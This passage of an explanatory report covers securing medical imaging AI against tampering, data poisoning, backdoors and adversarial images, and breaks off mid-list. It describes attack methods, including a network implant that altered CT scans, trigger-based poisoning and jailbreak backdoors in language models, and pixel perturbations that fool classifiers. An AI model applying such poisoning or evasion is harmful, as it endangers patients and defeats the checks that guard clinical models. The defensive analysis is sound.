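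Logs can show a hospital what an account did. For each X-ray, the classifier could record the time, the account that submitted the image, a fingerprint of the image, the model version and the score. If the score is 0.91 in the log but 0.09 in the worklist, someone or something changed it after the classifier produced it. The council also recommends logging changes to a model's parameters. An intruder who can edit the log can hide these changes, so the hospital should send a copy to a system that the classifier's administrators can't alter. Someone also has to compare the records, and the patient may have waited too long by then.

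### Encryption and signatures

Encryption in transit protects an image while it crosses the network. With TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, the archive proves its identity to the other machine with a certificate, and the two agree on secret keys. A person who taps the cable sees only scrambled data, and the receiving machine detects and rejects any data they change. DICOM supports TLS but does not require it, as *Web-Based DICOM Viewers* explains, so protection depends on the product and how the hospital sets it up.

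Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who steals a disk from the archive can't read the images without the key. Encryption does not stop an intruder who logs in with a valid account, because the archive decrypts the files for that account. The council recommends TLS 1.2 or later for transfers and AES-256, a standard cipher, for storage, with the keys kept in dedicated hardware.

Once an image reaches the other end of an encrypted connection, the connection no longer protects it. A digital signature stays with the image. The X-ray machine first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint *h* = H(image) that changes if even one pixel changes. It then combines the hash with a private key that only the machine holds:

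*s* = Sign(private key, *h*).

Any program that later opens the image can recalculate the hash and use the machine's public key to check that the signature *s* matches it. An intruder who edits the image can calculate a new hash, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. An unsigned hash stored beside the image is weak protection because the intruder can replace both.

The hospital also has to decide what the signature covers. DICOM allows a signature to cover a whole document or only some of its fields, according to *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*. If the machine signs only the pixels, an intruder can copy a healthy patient's X-ray, with its valid signature, into a sick patient's examination. Signing the patient and examination numbers with the pixels prevents this. But if the signature also covers the patient's name, it will fail whenever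 a clerk corrects its spelling, and staff who see many false alarms will learn to ignore them.

| Where the attacker makes the change | Encrypted transfer | Signature made at the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the detector, or in the scanner before it signs | No protection | No protection |
| On the cable between scanner and archive | Blocks the change | Reveals it |
| In the archive | No protection | Reveals it |
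| In the copy on its way to the classifier | Blocks changes on the network only | Reveals it, if the classifier's software checks |
| In infected viewing software | No protection | Reveals it only if other software checks |
| In the score or worklist | Blocks changes on the network only | No protection |

A signature works only if software checks it and refuses, or at least flags, unsigned images. Otherwise an intruder can delete the signature and leave an ordinary unsigned file. A hospital with ten new scanners that sign and two old ones that don't has to accept some unsigned images, so its software needs a list of the scanners that should sign.

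### What the CT-GAN study showed in 2019

Mirsky and colleagues showed how an intruder could exploit the lack of both protections. With a hospital's permission, they waited at night until cleaners opened the doors of the radiology department, and connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the imaging network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room about 20 metres away.

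The researchers scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the scan. The scanner's workstation sent it over the network twice, unencrypted to a web viewer and over TLS 1.2 to the archive. The contents of the TLS transmission were also readable, so a hospital that only checked that TLS was on would have missed the problem. Within ten minutes, the interception device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

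In a separate experiment, the team trained one neural network to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience then read 80 scans from a public dataset, without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. According to the paper's results table, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans from which the team had removed it. The paper's text gives higher success rates for removal, of 94% and 95.8%.

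The radiologists did only somewhat better once they knew about the attack. In a second test with 20 scans, added tumours still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time and removals 87% or 90%. The paper gives different figures in different places, but the difference hardly matters with so few scans. A cancer detection model that had won a major competition in 2017 diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. It still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removals, according to the paper's table, although the paper describes it as completely fooled.

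If the scanner had signed its scans and the viewing software had checked the signatures, the software would have detected any alteration by the device on the cable, however realistic the result looked. The hospital would still have needed working encryption to keep the scans private and protect the passwords. Signing also would not have helped if the intruder had infected the scanner's workstation and changed the scans before they were signed.

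The US health department responded to the study with a briefing, *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019). Mirsky and colleagues called digitally signing images at the scanner the best way to detect such an attack, but they had never seen a hospital archive use it, even though some suppliers offered it. An earlier paper, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, cites the lack of a widely used public key infrastructure as one obstacle. Such an infrastructure uses certificates to let a recipient confirm whose key made a signature. The evidence that hospitals rarely sign images is therefore old and partly anecdotal, and the internet scans of 2025 and 2026 do not update it because they did not look for signatures.

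### Checking that the model is the one the supplier released

Hashes and signatures protect model files in the same way. After training the classifier, the supplier calculates a hash of the file and signs it. The hospital verifies the signature before installing the model, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends. The check fails if someone has changed even one of the model's parameters since the supplier signed it.

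Repeating the signature check each time the software loads the model is safer, since an intruder could replace the file after installation. The signature should also cover the settings and the code that prepares images. Suppose the classifier moves an X-ray up the list when its score exceeds 0.5. An intruder who changes that threshold to 0.99 will stop most urgent cases from moving up, but the model file will still pass its check. The software also needs to compare version numbers, or an intruder could reinstall an old model with a known weakness and a valid signature.

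A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If somebody slipped poisoned images into the training data, the supplier could unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, and the signature check would still pass at every hospital. Detecting the backdoor requires evidence about the training data and the model's behaviour.

A hospital that uses an open-source model also has to decide whether to trust its source. The hospital can confirm that its download matches the hash on a public repository, but this check won't detect a backdoor that the uploader put in the model. The council advises hospitals to check who developed a model, what data they used and whether anyone still maintains it. Open-source models usually come without a warranty, so the hospital has nobody to claim against if the answers are wrong.

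### AI bills of materials and shared suppliers

An X-ray classifier may come from one company, run on another's cloud and use a network that a third company trained. In its April 2026 announcement, the Health Sector Coordinating Council says many healthcare organisations work with incomplete or outdated lists of their suppliers. A supplier can also add AI to an existing product through an update, without a new purchase.

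An AI bill of materials is meant to make these dependencies visible. The council recommends that hospitals require one for every high or critical risk system, covering:

- the foundation models in the product, with their versions and providers (a foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks);
- a summary of where the data for that adaptation came from and the basis for consent;
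- software libraries and development kits, with versions;
- outside services that the product calls;
- the company and region that host the model;
- subcontractors, including the supplier's own suppliers;
- known limitations, ways in which the product can fail and situations in which nobody should use it.

This goes well beyond the software list that US law requires for medical devices. Its main use is to find affected products quickly when a developer announces a flaw in a particular model. A hospital with searchable lists can do this in minutes instead of writing to every supplier. But the list is only the supplier's account of its product. Suppliers may withhold details of training data as trade secrets, and the council then leaves hospitals to decide how detailed a summary to accept. A list also goes out of date unless the supplier reissues it with each important release.

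The lists may show that several products depend on the same foundation model. Suppose a hospital has five products and each foundation model has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the five products use five separate models and the risks are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032, or about 3 in a billion.

If all five products use the same model, the chance that they all fail together is 2%. Separate models make a hospital-wide failure very unlikely, but they also give attackers more targets. The chance that at least one product fails rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. For drafting routine letters, separate models may not be worth the cost of extra contracts. They make more sense where two products are supposed to back each other up, such as an X-ray classifier and software that checks its results.

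The council asks hospitals to record which model each product uses and to work out what would happen if it became unavailable or unsafe. Diversifying models is harder, because a hospital usually can't choose the model inside a product.

### Limiting what an outsider can learn by asking

Model extraction depends on getting many answers from a model, so the obvious defence is to limit queries. The council recommends doing this for models that outsiders can reach, and monitoring for very high query volumes or queries that seem to map out where the model's answer changes.

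A query limit has to leave room for normal work. Suppose a hospital sends 300 X-rays a day to a classifier in the supplier's cloud, and the supplier allows 450. An attacker who has stolen the hospital's account can add 100 queries a day without reaching the limit and will have 3,000 answers after a month. That is more than enough for most of the query-based evasion attacks described earlier, though whether it is enough to make a useful copy depends on the model. The limit gives staff more time to notice the extra queries, but does little if nobody monitors the account.

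Monitoring works best against attacks that look unusual. Hundreds of nearly identical X-rays of one chest should stand out, because no hospital produces them. An attacker who submits ordinary X-rays from a public dataset would be much harder to spot. Suppliers can also limit what the classifier reveals in each answer. The worklist only needs a yes or no on whether a case is urgent, so the classifier could return that and keep the exact score in a protected log. This makes copying the model slower but doesn't prevent it.

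These measures do not help if an intruder can copy the model file from a server inside the hospital. Access control and encrypted storage help protect against this.

### Screening patient data sent to outside AI services

Patient data can also leak without an attack, for instance when a doctor pastes a discharge letter into a public chatbot to shorten it. Data-loss screening software checks what staff and systems send to outside AI services. The council wants this software to block or remove recognisable patient details, such as medical record numbers and US social security numbers, and to allow transfers only to approved services. In the US, an outside service that handles patient information for a hospital must also sign a contract to protect that information.

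The software is good at finding identifiers with a fixed format, such as a nine-digit social security number, but could easily miss "the headteacher at the village school, admitted on Tuesday after an overdose", which might identify the patient to anyone who lives nearby. Similarly, a program that clears the patient's name from an image's DICOM header may leave the name in the pixels. Stricter rules catch more identifiers but also remove details the AI service needs, such as a date of birth in a question about a child's drug dose.

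Screening at the hospital's network boundary can't stop a doctor from photographing a screen with a personal phone, so the council combines it with rules on which tools staff may use, regular training and, where possible, managed browsers. Providing an approved tool that works well is probably as important as any of these, since it gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones.

### Old equipment and small hospitals

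Some equipment can't support these controls. The archive supplier told Mirsky and colleagues that some systems could not encrypt traffic. Others can encrypt it but run very old software. Huq and Alves found 321 exposed installations of a 2009 version of one image viewer. Replacing a working scanner because of its software is expensive, and hospitals may keep one for many years.

The usual solution is to isolate the equipment. Eichelberg and colleagues cite advice from the EU's cybersecurity agency to put devices with known vulnerabilities on a separate part of the network or not connect them at all. A hospital can also place a small gateway computer beside an old scanner to encrypt and sign its images. This protects the images after they leave the gateway, but not on the cable between the scanner and the gateway. In the 2019 test the intruders were in the scanner room, so the gateway would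 need to be in a locked cabinet and the door to the room would need to be kept shut.

A hospital with two IT staff cannot do everything at once. It should first take DICOM systems off the public internet and let the archive accept connections only from known machines, which mostly requires changing firewall settings. Next, it could set up separate administrator accounts and isolate the oldest devices, since these steps limit the damage from many kinds of attack. Encrypting traffic between scanners and the archive is worth doing as equipment allows. Image signing can probably wait until the hospital buys new scanners and viewing software, when it can require both to support signatures and test that they work together.

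Moving the archive to a cloud provider can save a small team some maintenance, but it does not determine who is allowed to connect to the archive. Of the exposed servers that Huq and Alves found, 1,119, or 31%, were in the cloud. The hospital still has to check the access settings itself or name a supplier in the contract to do it.

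## Protecting training data and limiting the influence of any one record

The X-ray classifier learns from images that technicians upload and labels that radiologists assign, and its supplier probably started from a base model that another organisation trained. Anyone involved in these steps can add a bad record through their normal work, and network zones and signatures do little to stop them. Suppliers and hospitals therefore need ways to keep bad records out and to limit the damage from any that get in.

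### How a few records can change a model

Training repeats one step many times. The model predicts an answer for a record, and the training software compares that answer with the label and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A poisoned record goes through the same step as a clean one.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used a very simple classifier to work out which poisoned records have the most effect. The same algebra helps explain why so few can be enough. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features of an X-ray to estimate the probability *p* that the patient is healthy. One feature, *x*, is 1 if a small mark appears in the corner of the image and 0 if it doesn't. For an image with the label "healthy", training changes the weight on that feature by

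Δ*w* = η × *x* × (1 − *p*),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Clean images have no mark, so *x* is 0 and the weight stays where it is, however many of them there are.

An attacker now adds X-rays of collapsed lungs that carry the mark and the label "healthy". If the classifier starts by giving each one a 10% chance of being healthy and η is 0.05, the first image adds 0.045 to the weight and later ones add a little less. After about 60 of them, whatever the size of the clean dataset, the mark cancels out the signs of disease and the classifier starts to classify marked images as healthy.

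Real networks are more complicated, because many features share the same parameters and clean images can partly undo the change. But training usually goes through the data several times. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that 250 poisoned samples result in 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes.

The false labels in this example make it a "dirty-label" attack. In a "clean-label" attack, every label is correct. The attacker might add the mark only to X-rays of healthy patients, so that the model learns to associate the mark with health. These attacks tend to be weaker, but a radiologist can't detect them by checking the labels.

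### Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

In the 2026 analysis published by JMIR, Abtahi and colleagues combined findings from 41 security studies with eight hypothetical scenarios. Their range of 100 to 500 samples does not come from their own experiments, and their figure of 6 to 12 months for a typical detection delay is also an estimate. The main text cites five studies for the sample range, and at least four of them did not involve a medical model.

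Wan and colleagues, one of the four groups, trained general language models to judge the sentiment and toxicity of text, and added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to the training data. When those examples were deliberately mislabelled, the models misjudged nearly all negative passages that mentioned James Bond, the trigger, across 13 tasks that the researchers had not poisoned. But the training set contained only about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned ones made up about 2% of it, a far larger share than a few hundred images among a million.

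In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tampered with the human ratings that developers use to steer a chatbot, in order to plant a backdoor. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings corrupted the reward model, which learns what the raters prefer. The backdoor survived into the finished chatbot only at higher poisoning rates, which the researchers called "likely impractical". Abtahi and colleagues cite this work for attacks that succeed with less than 1% of the data poisoned, but don't mention that corrupting the finished chatbot took higher rates.

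For image classifiers, Abtahi and colleagues claim that an attacker needs roughly 200 to 400 images whether the training set holds 10,000 or a million. They cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, an early study of backdoors. In the preprint, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs. The traffic-sign network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. In the digit experiment, they reported success with as little as 10% of the training data poisoned, and did not compare datasets of different sizes.

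Abtahi and colleagues also rely on *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) to argue that percentages are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. The study supports this, since the success of attacks on 1% of the data varied with the size of the dataset, with no consistent trend. But it also gives a reason to doubt that a few hundred samples are always enough. The researchers trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 500 clean-label poisons in it. The best of six attacks succeeded in 26% of trials, and each of the others in less than 3%.

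Randomly flipping and cropping images during training, which many developers already do to improve accuracy, made some attacks much less successful. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%.

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) also poisoned a model that uses intensive care records to predict deaths, in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* is a case study of clinical language models in breast cancer. Neither is among the five works behind the 100 to 500 range, though the JMIR analysis lists further studies in an appendix. The range is reasonable evidence that some attacks work with a few hundred samples in a laboratory, but hospitals should not treat it as a measured threshold for an X-ray classifier.

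### The experiment with 250 documents

The strongest evidence that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models received more text, as is normal practice, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

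The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained 72 models and measured how much less predictable each model's writing became after the trigger, on a scale where a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

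The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset. This is closer to what a medical supplier would do. They taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

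It is uncertain how far these results apply to medicine. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more selective one may take more examples to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test image classifiers, or whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Suppliers can still learn from the study that adding more clean data is not a dependable defence.

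### Medical misinformation in training text

An attacker may not need a trigger to make a language model give bad medical advice. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to a summary from the US agency for healthcare quality (AHRQ), *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

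The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that in the attack with the least poison, where misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, the model gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts 4.8% more often. That is a modest increase from very little text. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

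Standard language benchmarks did not reveal the attack. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones, probably because a benchmark covers a wide range of questions and the false claims affected only a few of them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers should not use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety, and recommends tests specifically for misinformation.

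Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers. It flags claims not supported by biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The review reports a precision of 81.3%, but the precision calculated from the other two figures is about 80.3%. With either figure, roughly one flag in five was a false alarm, and that proportion would rise in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

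The check works on outputs, so it can also catch errors that did not come from the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a finished model by directly editing 1.1% of its weights, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Screening the training data would not have prevented this, though a signature on the model file might have revealed it.

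### Protecting the training set, from intake to retraining

A provenance record shows where each item of training data came from. For an X-ray, it could include the hospital, the scanner, the date, the accounts that uploaded and labelled the image, a fingerprint of the file and the model versions trained on it. If a hospital later finds that one account submitted false images, the supplier can find everything else that account submitted and every model trained on its data.

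A record can have sound provenance and still be false. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 200 to 500 people paid to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. An AI scribe accurately records each conversation, and the health system later trains other models on the notes. Every note would list a real clinic, date and clinician. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent.

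Language models train on so much text that having experts read all of it is impractical and too expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Developers can more realistically vet their sources, for example by giving more weight to clinical guidelines than to anonymous web pages, and record where each document came from.

**Access control on labels** makes dirty-label attacks harder. The technician who uploads an image should not be able to label it, and nobody should be able to change a label without leaving a record of the old one. A second radiologist can also read a random sample. If 250 of 20,000 labels are false and the second reader checks 1,000 images, the sample will contain about 12 false labels. Abtahi and colleagues report that radiologists disagree on around 3% to 5% of cases even in expert panels, so the reader will also dispute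 30 to 50 labels assigned in good faith, and the attack may look like ordinary disagreement. The attack is easier to see if the supplier sorts the disputes by account and finds that one person assigned 12 of the disputed labels.

Outlier screening flags records that don't fit with the rest, such as images that are unusually hard for the model to learn or groups of images that produce an unusual pattern inside the network. Wan and colleagues removed many of their poisoned examples by flagging the training examples with the highest error, but they judged the protection moderate overall, and it lowered the model's accuracy on normal text.

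Suppose a dataset of a million images contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screening program catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of clean images. It will flag 200 poisoned images and about 10,000 clean ones, so radiologists would have to review about 50 flagged images to find each poisoned one. Deleting every flagged image would be quicker, but many of the clean ones are likely to show rare diseases or unusual anatomy, which the classifier has too few examples of.

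The screening could still be worthwhile, because the attack may need more than the 50 poisoned images that would remain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, cutting the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 100 would have been enough to stop the attack. Nobody has established the equivalent number for an X-ray classifier, and an attacker who expects screening can submit more images or make them harder to spot.

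A backdoor test looks for hidden behaviour in the trained model that ordinary validation does not reveal. In the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. Testers can search for a small change that makes many different X-rays produce the same wrong answer, or add marks that occur on real films, such as side markers and text labels, and check whether the answer changes.

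They can also use explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* describes a way to test such maps on a deliberately backdoored COVID-19 X-ray classifier, by checking whether the highlighted area matches the trigger. The researchers knew where the trigger was, but a hospital would not know that, or even whether there was one. The attack by Joe and colleagues would be harder still to find this way, because its trigger was a pattern of missing values in the patient's record, and each value that was present could look normal.

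If a test finds a backdoor, deleting the poisoned records does not remove it from the model. The supplier has to retrain the model, ideally from a dated copy of the dataset that nobody can edit and from a base model it trusts. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data takes less computing but is less reliable. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

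The trusted copy also has to predate the attack. If detection takes about 6 to 12 months, as estimated, a supplier that keeps only the last three months of copies may have no clean one left. Older copies lack recent cases, so the supplier would need to check newer records and add them back. It would then have to validate the new model before hospitals could use it.

### When several hospitals train one model

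In federated learning, a central server combines the hospitals' model updates but never receives their records, so it cannot screen the records and has to assess each hospital by its updates.

Suppose five hospitals propose changes to one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 20, and the last comes from an attacker. Averaging gives

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 20) / 5 = 4.8,

so one hospital has moved the parameter almost five times as far as any honest hospital wanted. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. Using the median, or discarding the extremes before averaging, is called robust aggregation. The server does the same for every parameter in the model.

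The median fails if attackers control three of the five hospitals. It can also fail against a single attacker who works gradually and never sends an outlier such as 20. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers kept their updates within the normal range and still got past robust aggregation. A hospital with a few hundred poisoned images might not need to disguise its update, because ordinary training on those images would produce it.

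Honest updates can also look malicious. If the fifth hospital treated only children, it might send 3.0 because children's chests look different and its scanners use different settings. The mean would be 1.4, but the median would still be 1.0, so the shared model would learn almost nothing from that hospital about this parameter. A rule that excludes outliers might remove the hospital altogether. The model would then perform worse on children, and the other four hospitals might not notice.

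Statistics alone cannot show whether a hospital is unusual or hostile. The server could compare each hospital's updates with its earlier ones, since a children's hospital's updates should differ from other hospitals' in much the same way every month. Someone can also ask the hospital about a sudden change before excluding it.

Secure aggregation, a privacy measure, complicates the job further because the server sees only the total of the updates, and it cannot calculate a median from a total of 24. Cryptographic methods can find the median while keeping the updates hidden, but they add overhead and complexity, so the hospitals have to decide early which risk worries them more.

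These choices could soon matter on a much larger scale because the EU plans to connect health data from 27 countries through the European Health Data Space. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the scheme's detailed measures, and Abtahi and colleagues want those measures to require robust aggregation and tests against attacks.

### How differentially private training works

The usual method of differential privacy limits the influence of every record, honest or not, by changing the training step as follows:

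1. The software picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each. The gradient is the list of parameter changes that would reduce the model's error on that record.
2. It shortens, or "clips", every gradient *g* that is longer than a chosen limit *C*, by multiplying it by *C* / ‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is its length.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.
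4. It divides the result by the batch size, updates the model and adds the step to a running total of the privacy used.

If *C* is 1, a record with a gradient of length 20 has no more influence than a record with a gradient of length 1. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether any particular record was in the training data.

The formal definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it might produce,

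P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one patient's record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to the ε used for changes to pixels. The method above meets a slightly weaker version of the definition, which adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

The guarantee limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray was in the training set. Ignoring δ, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after studying the model is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, it is 99.97%, so the guarantee barely limits the attacker.

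Real attacks may fall well short of those limits. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* reports that several experiments have linked the privacy budget ε to the success of membership inference and training data reconstruction attacks. The paper treats the choice of ε as a policy decision that technical risk estimates can inform but not settle.

### Why the guarantee fades against hundreds of records

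Differential privacy may also help defend against poisoning because it limits the influence of each record, but the guarantee weakens as an attacker contributes more records, and an attacker may contribute hundreds. Each additional record can multiply the probability of a given training outcome by up to another e^ε, so for *k* records the limit is e^(*k*ε).

With 250 records and a very strict ε of 0.01, *k*ε is 2.5 and the limit is e^2.5, or about 12. If training on clean data had a 1% chance of producing a model that misses collapsed lungs in marked images, the poisoned records would be guaranteed to raise that chance to at most about 12%, though this might not reassure a hospital much.

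At ε = 1, the limit for 250 records is e^250, a number with 109 digits. A probability can't exceed 100%, so this limit is useless. Even five records are too many in this example, because e^5 is about 148, and 148 times 1% is more than 100%.

An attack may still fail when the bound is too loose to rule it out. Clipping stops a few records with huge gradients from dominating the training, and noise may drown out a weak backdoor. Experiments with actual poisoning attacks would have to confirm these benefits, because the privacy guarantee doesn't ensure them. Making ε small enough to ensure them would take a great deal of noise.

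### What privacy costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost to that noise varies widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, collects results from studies that trained models with and without it:

| Data | Accuracy without differential privacy | Accuracy with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images (dermoscopy) | 69% | 61% at ε = 10; about 43% at ε = 3 |
| Brain MRI | 88% | 78% at ε = 5.6 |
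| Chest CT | 99.5% | 97.4% at ε = 8 |
| Chest X-ray | 99% | About 90% at ε = 0.3 |
| Tissue slides (histopathology) | 82% | 78% at ε = 10; 81% at ε = 2.9 |

Comparing rows is risky because the studies used different tasks, models and datasets. Results on the tissue slides were better with stricter privacy, which suggests that other differences between the experiments can matter as much as ε. Still, every model in the table lost some accuracy, and no study used an ε close to the 0.01 needed for a meaningful guarantee against 250 records.

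The noise does more harm when the dataset is small, because there are fewer patients to average it out. Small datasets are common in medicine. Even algorithms approved for diagnostic use have often been trained on fewer than 1,000 cases from a single centre, according to research cited in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*.

The same problem affects small groups of patients within a large dataset. Suppose a batch contains 495 patients with common conditions and 5 with a rare one, *C* is 1, and the noise in a given direction is typically about 2. If the gradients for the patients with common conditions all point in the same direction, they can add up to 495, and the noise is about 0.4% of that. The gradients for the patients with the rare condition can add up to at most 5, and the noise is about 40% of that. Clipping can make this worse because the model makes larger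 errors on unfamiliar cases, so their gradients are often the ones it shortens.

The measured effect on medical images has been milder than this example might suggest. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, private training reduced accuracy but mostly did not widen the gaps between patients of different ages or sexes. However, difficult diagnoses and some subgroups appeared to lose more accuracy than average. A hospital offered a privately trained classifier should therefore ask for its accuracy on each important patient group, with and without the privacy method, as well as its overall accuracy and the value of ε.

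## How robust training works

Robust training prepares a model for images that someone alters once it is in use, such as a tampered X-ray, which checks on training data cannot catch. Input purification instead tries to clean these images before the model reads them. Developers mainly use two methods of robust training: adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it, and randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of each image and the most common result is used.

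### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose the X-ray classifier is linear. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, *xᵢ*, by a weight, *wᵢ*, then adds up the results and a constant, *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*.

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and *n* is the number of pixels. The score *s* is the log-odds of a collapsed lung, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 2.0 means a probability of 88%.

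An attacker who wants a lower score darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. If each pixel changes by ε, every change pushes the score the same way, and it falls by

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|) = ε × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average absolute weight. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If *m* is 0.01 and each pixel changes by one grey level out of 255, the fall is

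(1/255) × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 1.97.

A change of one grey level lowers the score from 2.0 to about 0.03 and the probability from 88% to 51%. A second grey level would lower the probability to about 13%. Nobody would notice either change on a screen.

Random changes of the same size are almost harmless. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down one grey level at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.009, which is 224 times less than under the attack. The attack is also weaker on images with fewer pixels. On a 28 by 28 image with the same average weight, an attacker who changed each pixel by one grey level would lower the score by only 0.03.

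In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing the pixels by a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That change is far larger than one grey level, but people can still read the digits.

Because a deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error, all in a single step. A non-linear network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting digits.

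The linear calculation is only an approximation for deep networks. A typical deep network follows one linear formula in a small region around an image and a different one in the next region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, which contradicts the assumption that a single formula holds along the whole path. Small coordinated changes still add up, but the attacker can't calculate their total effect in advance and does better to recompute the gradient along the way.

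### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make within the budget:

min over θ of E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

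The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of model parameters, which the developer controls.
- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label.
- E is the average over the images and labels the model is meant to handle.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image, and δᵢ the change to pixel *i*.
- ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel may change.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*.

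The inner "max" represents the attack and the outer "min" the defence. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and make the loss small enough for every image, no change within the budget would fool the model. Solving the inner problem exactly takes too long for a deep network, so the training software searches for a damaging change and treats it as the worst one.

### One training step

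Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent, the same kind of repeated attack that defeated Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier. Applied to a batch of X-rays, one training step goes like this:

1. The software adds a small random change to each image, within the budget.
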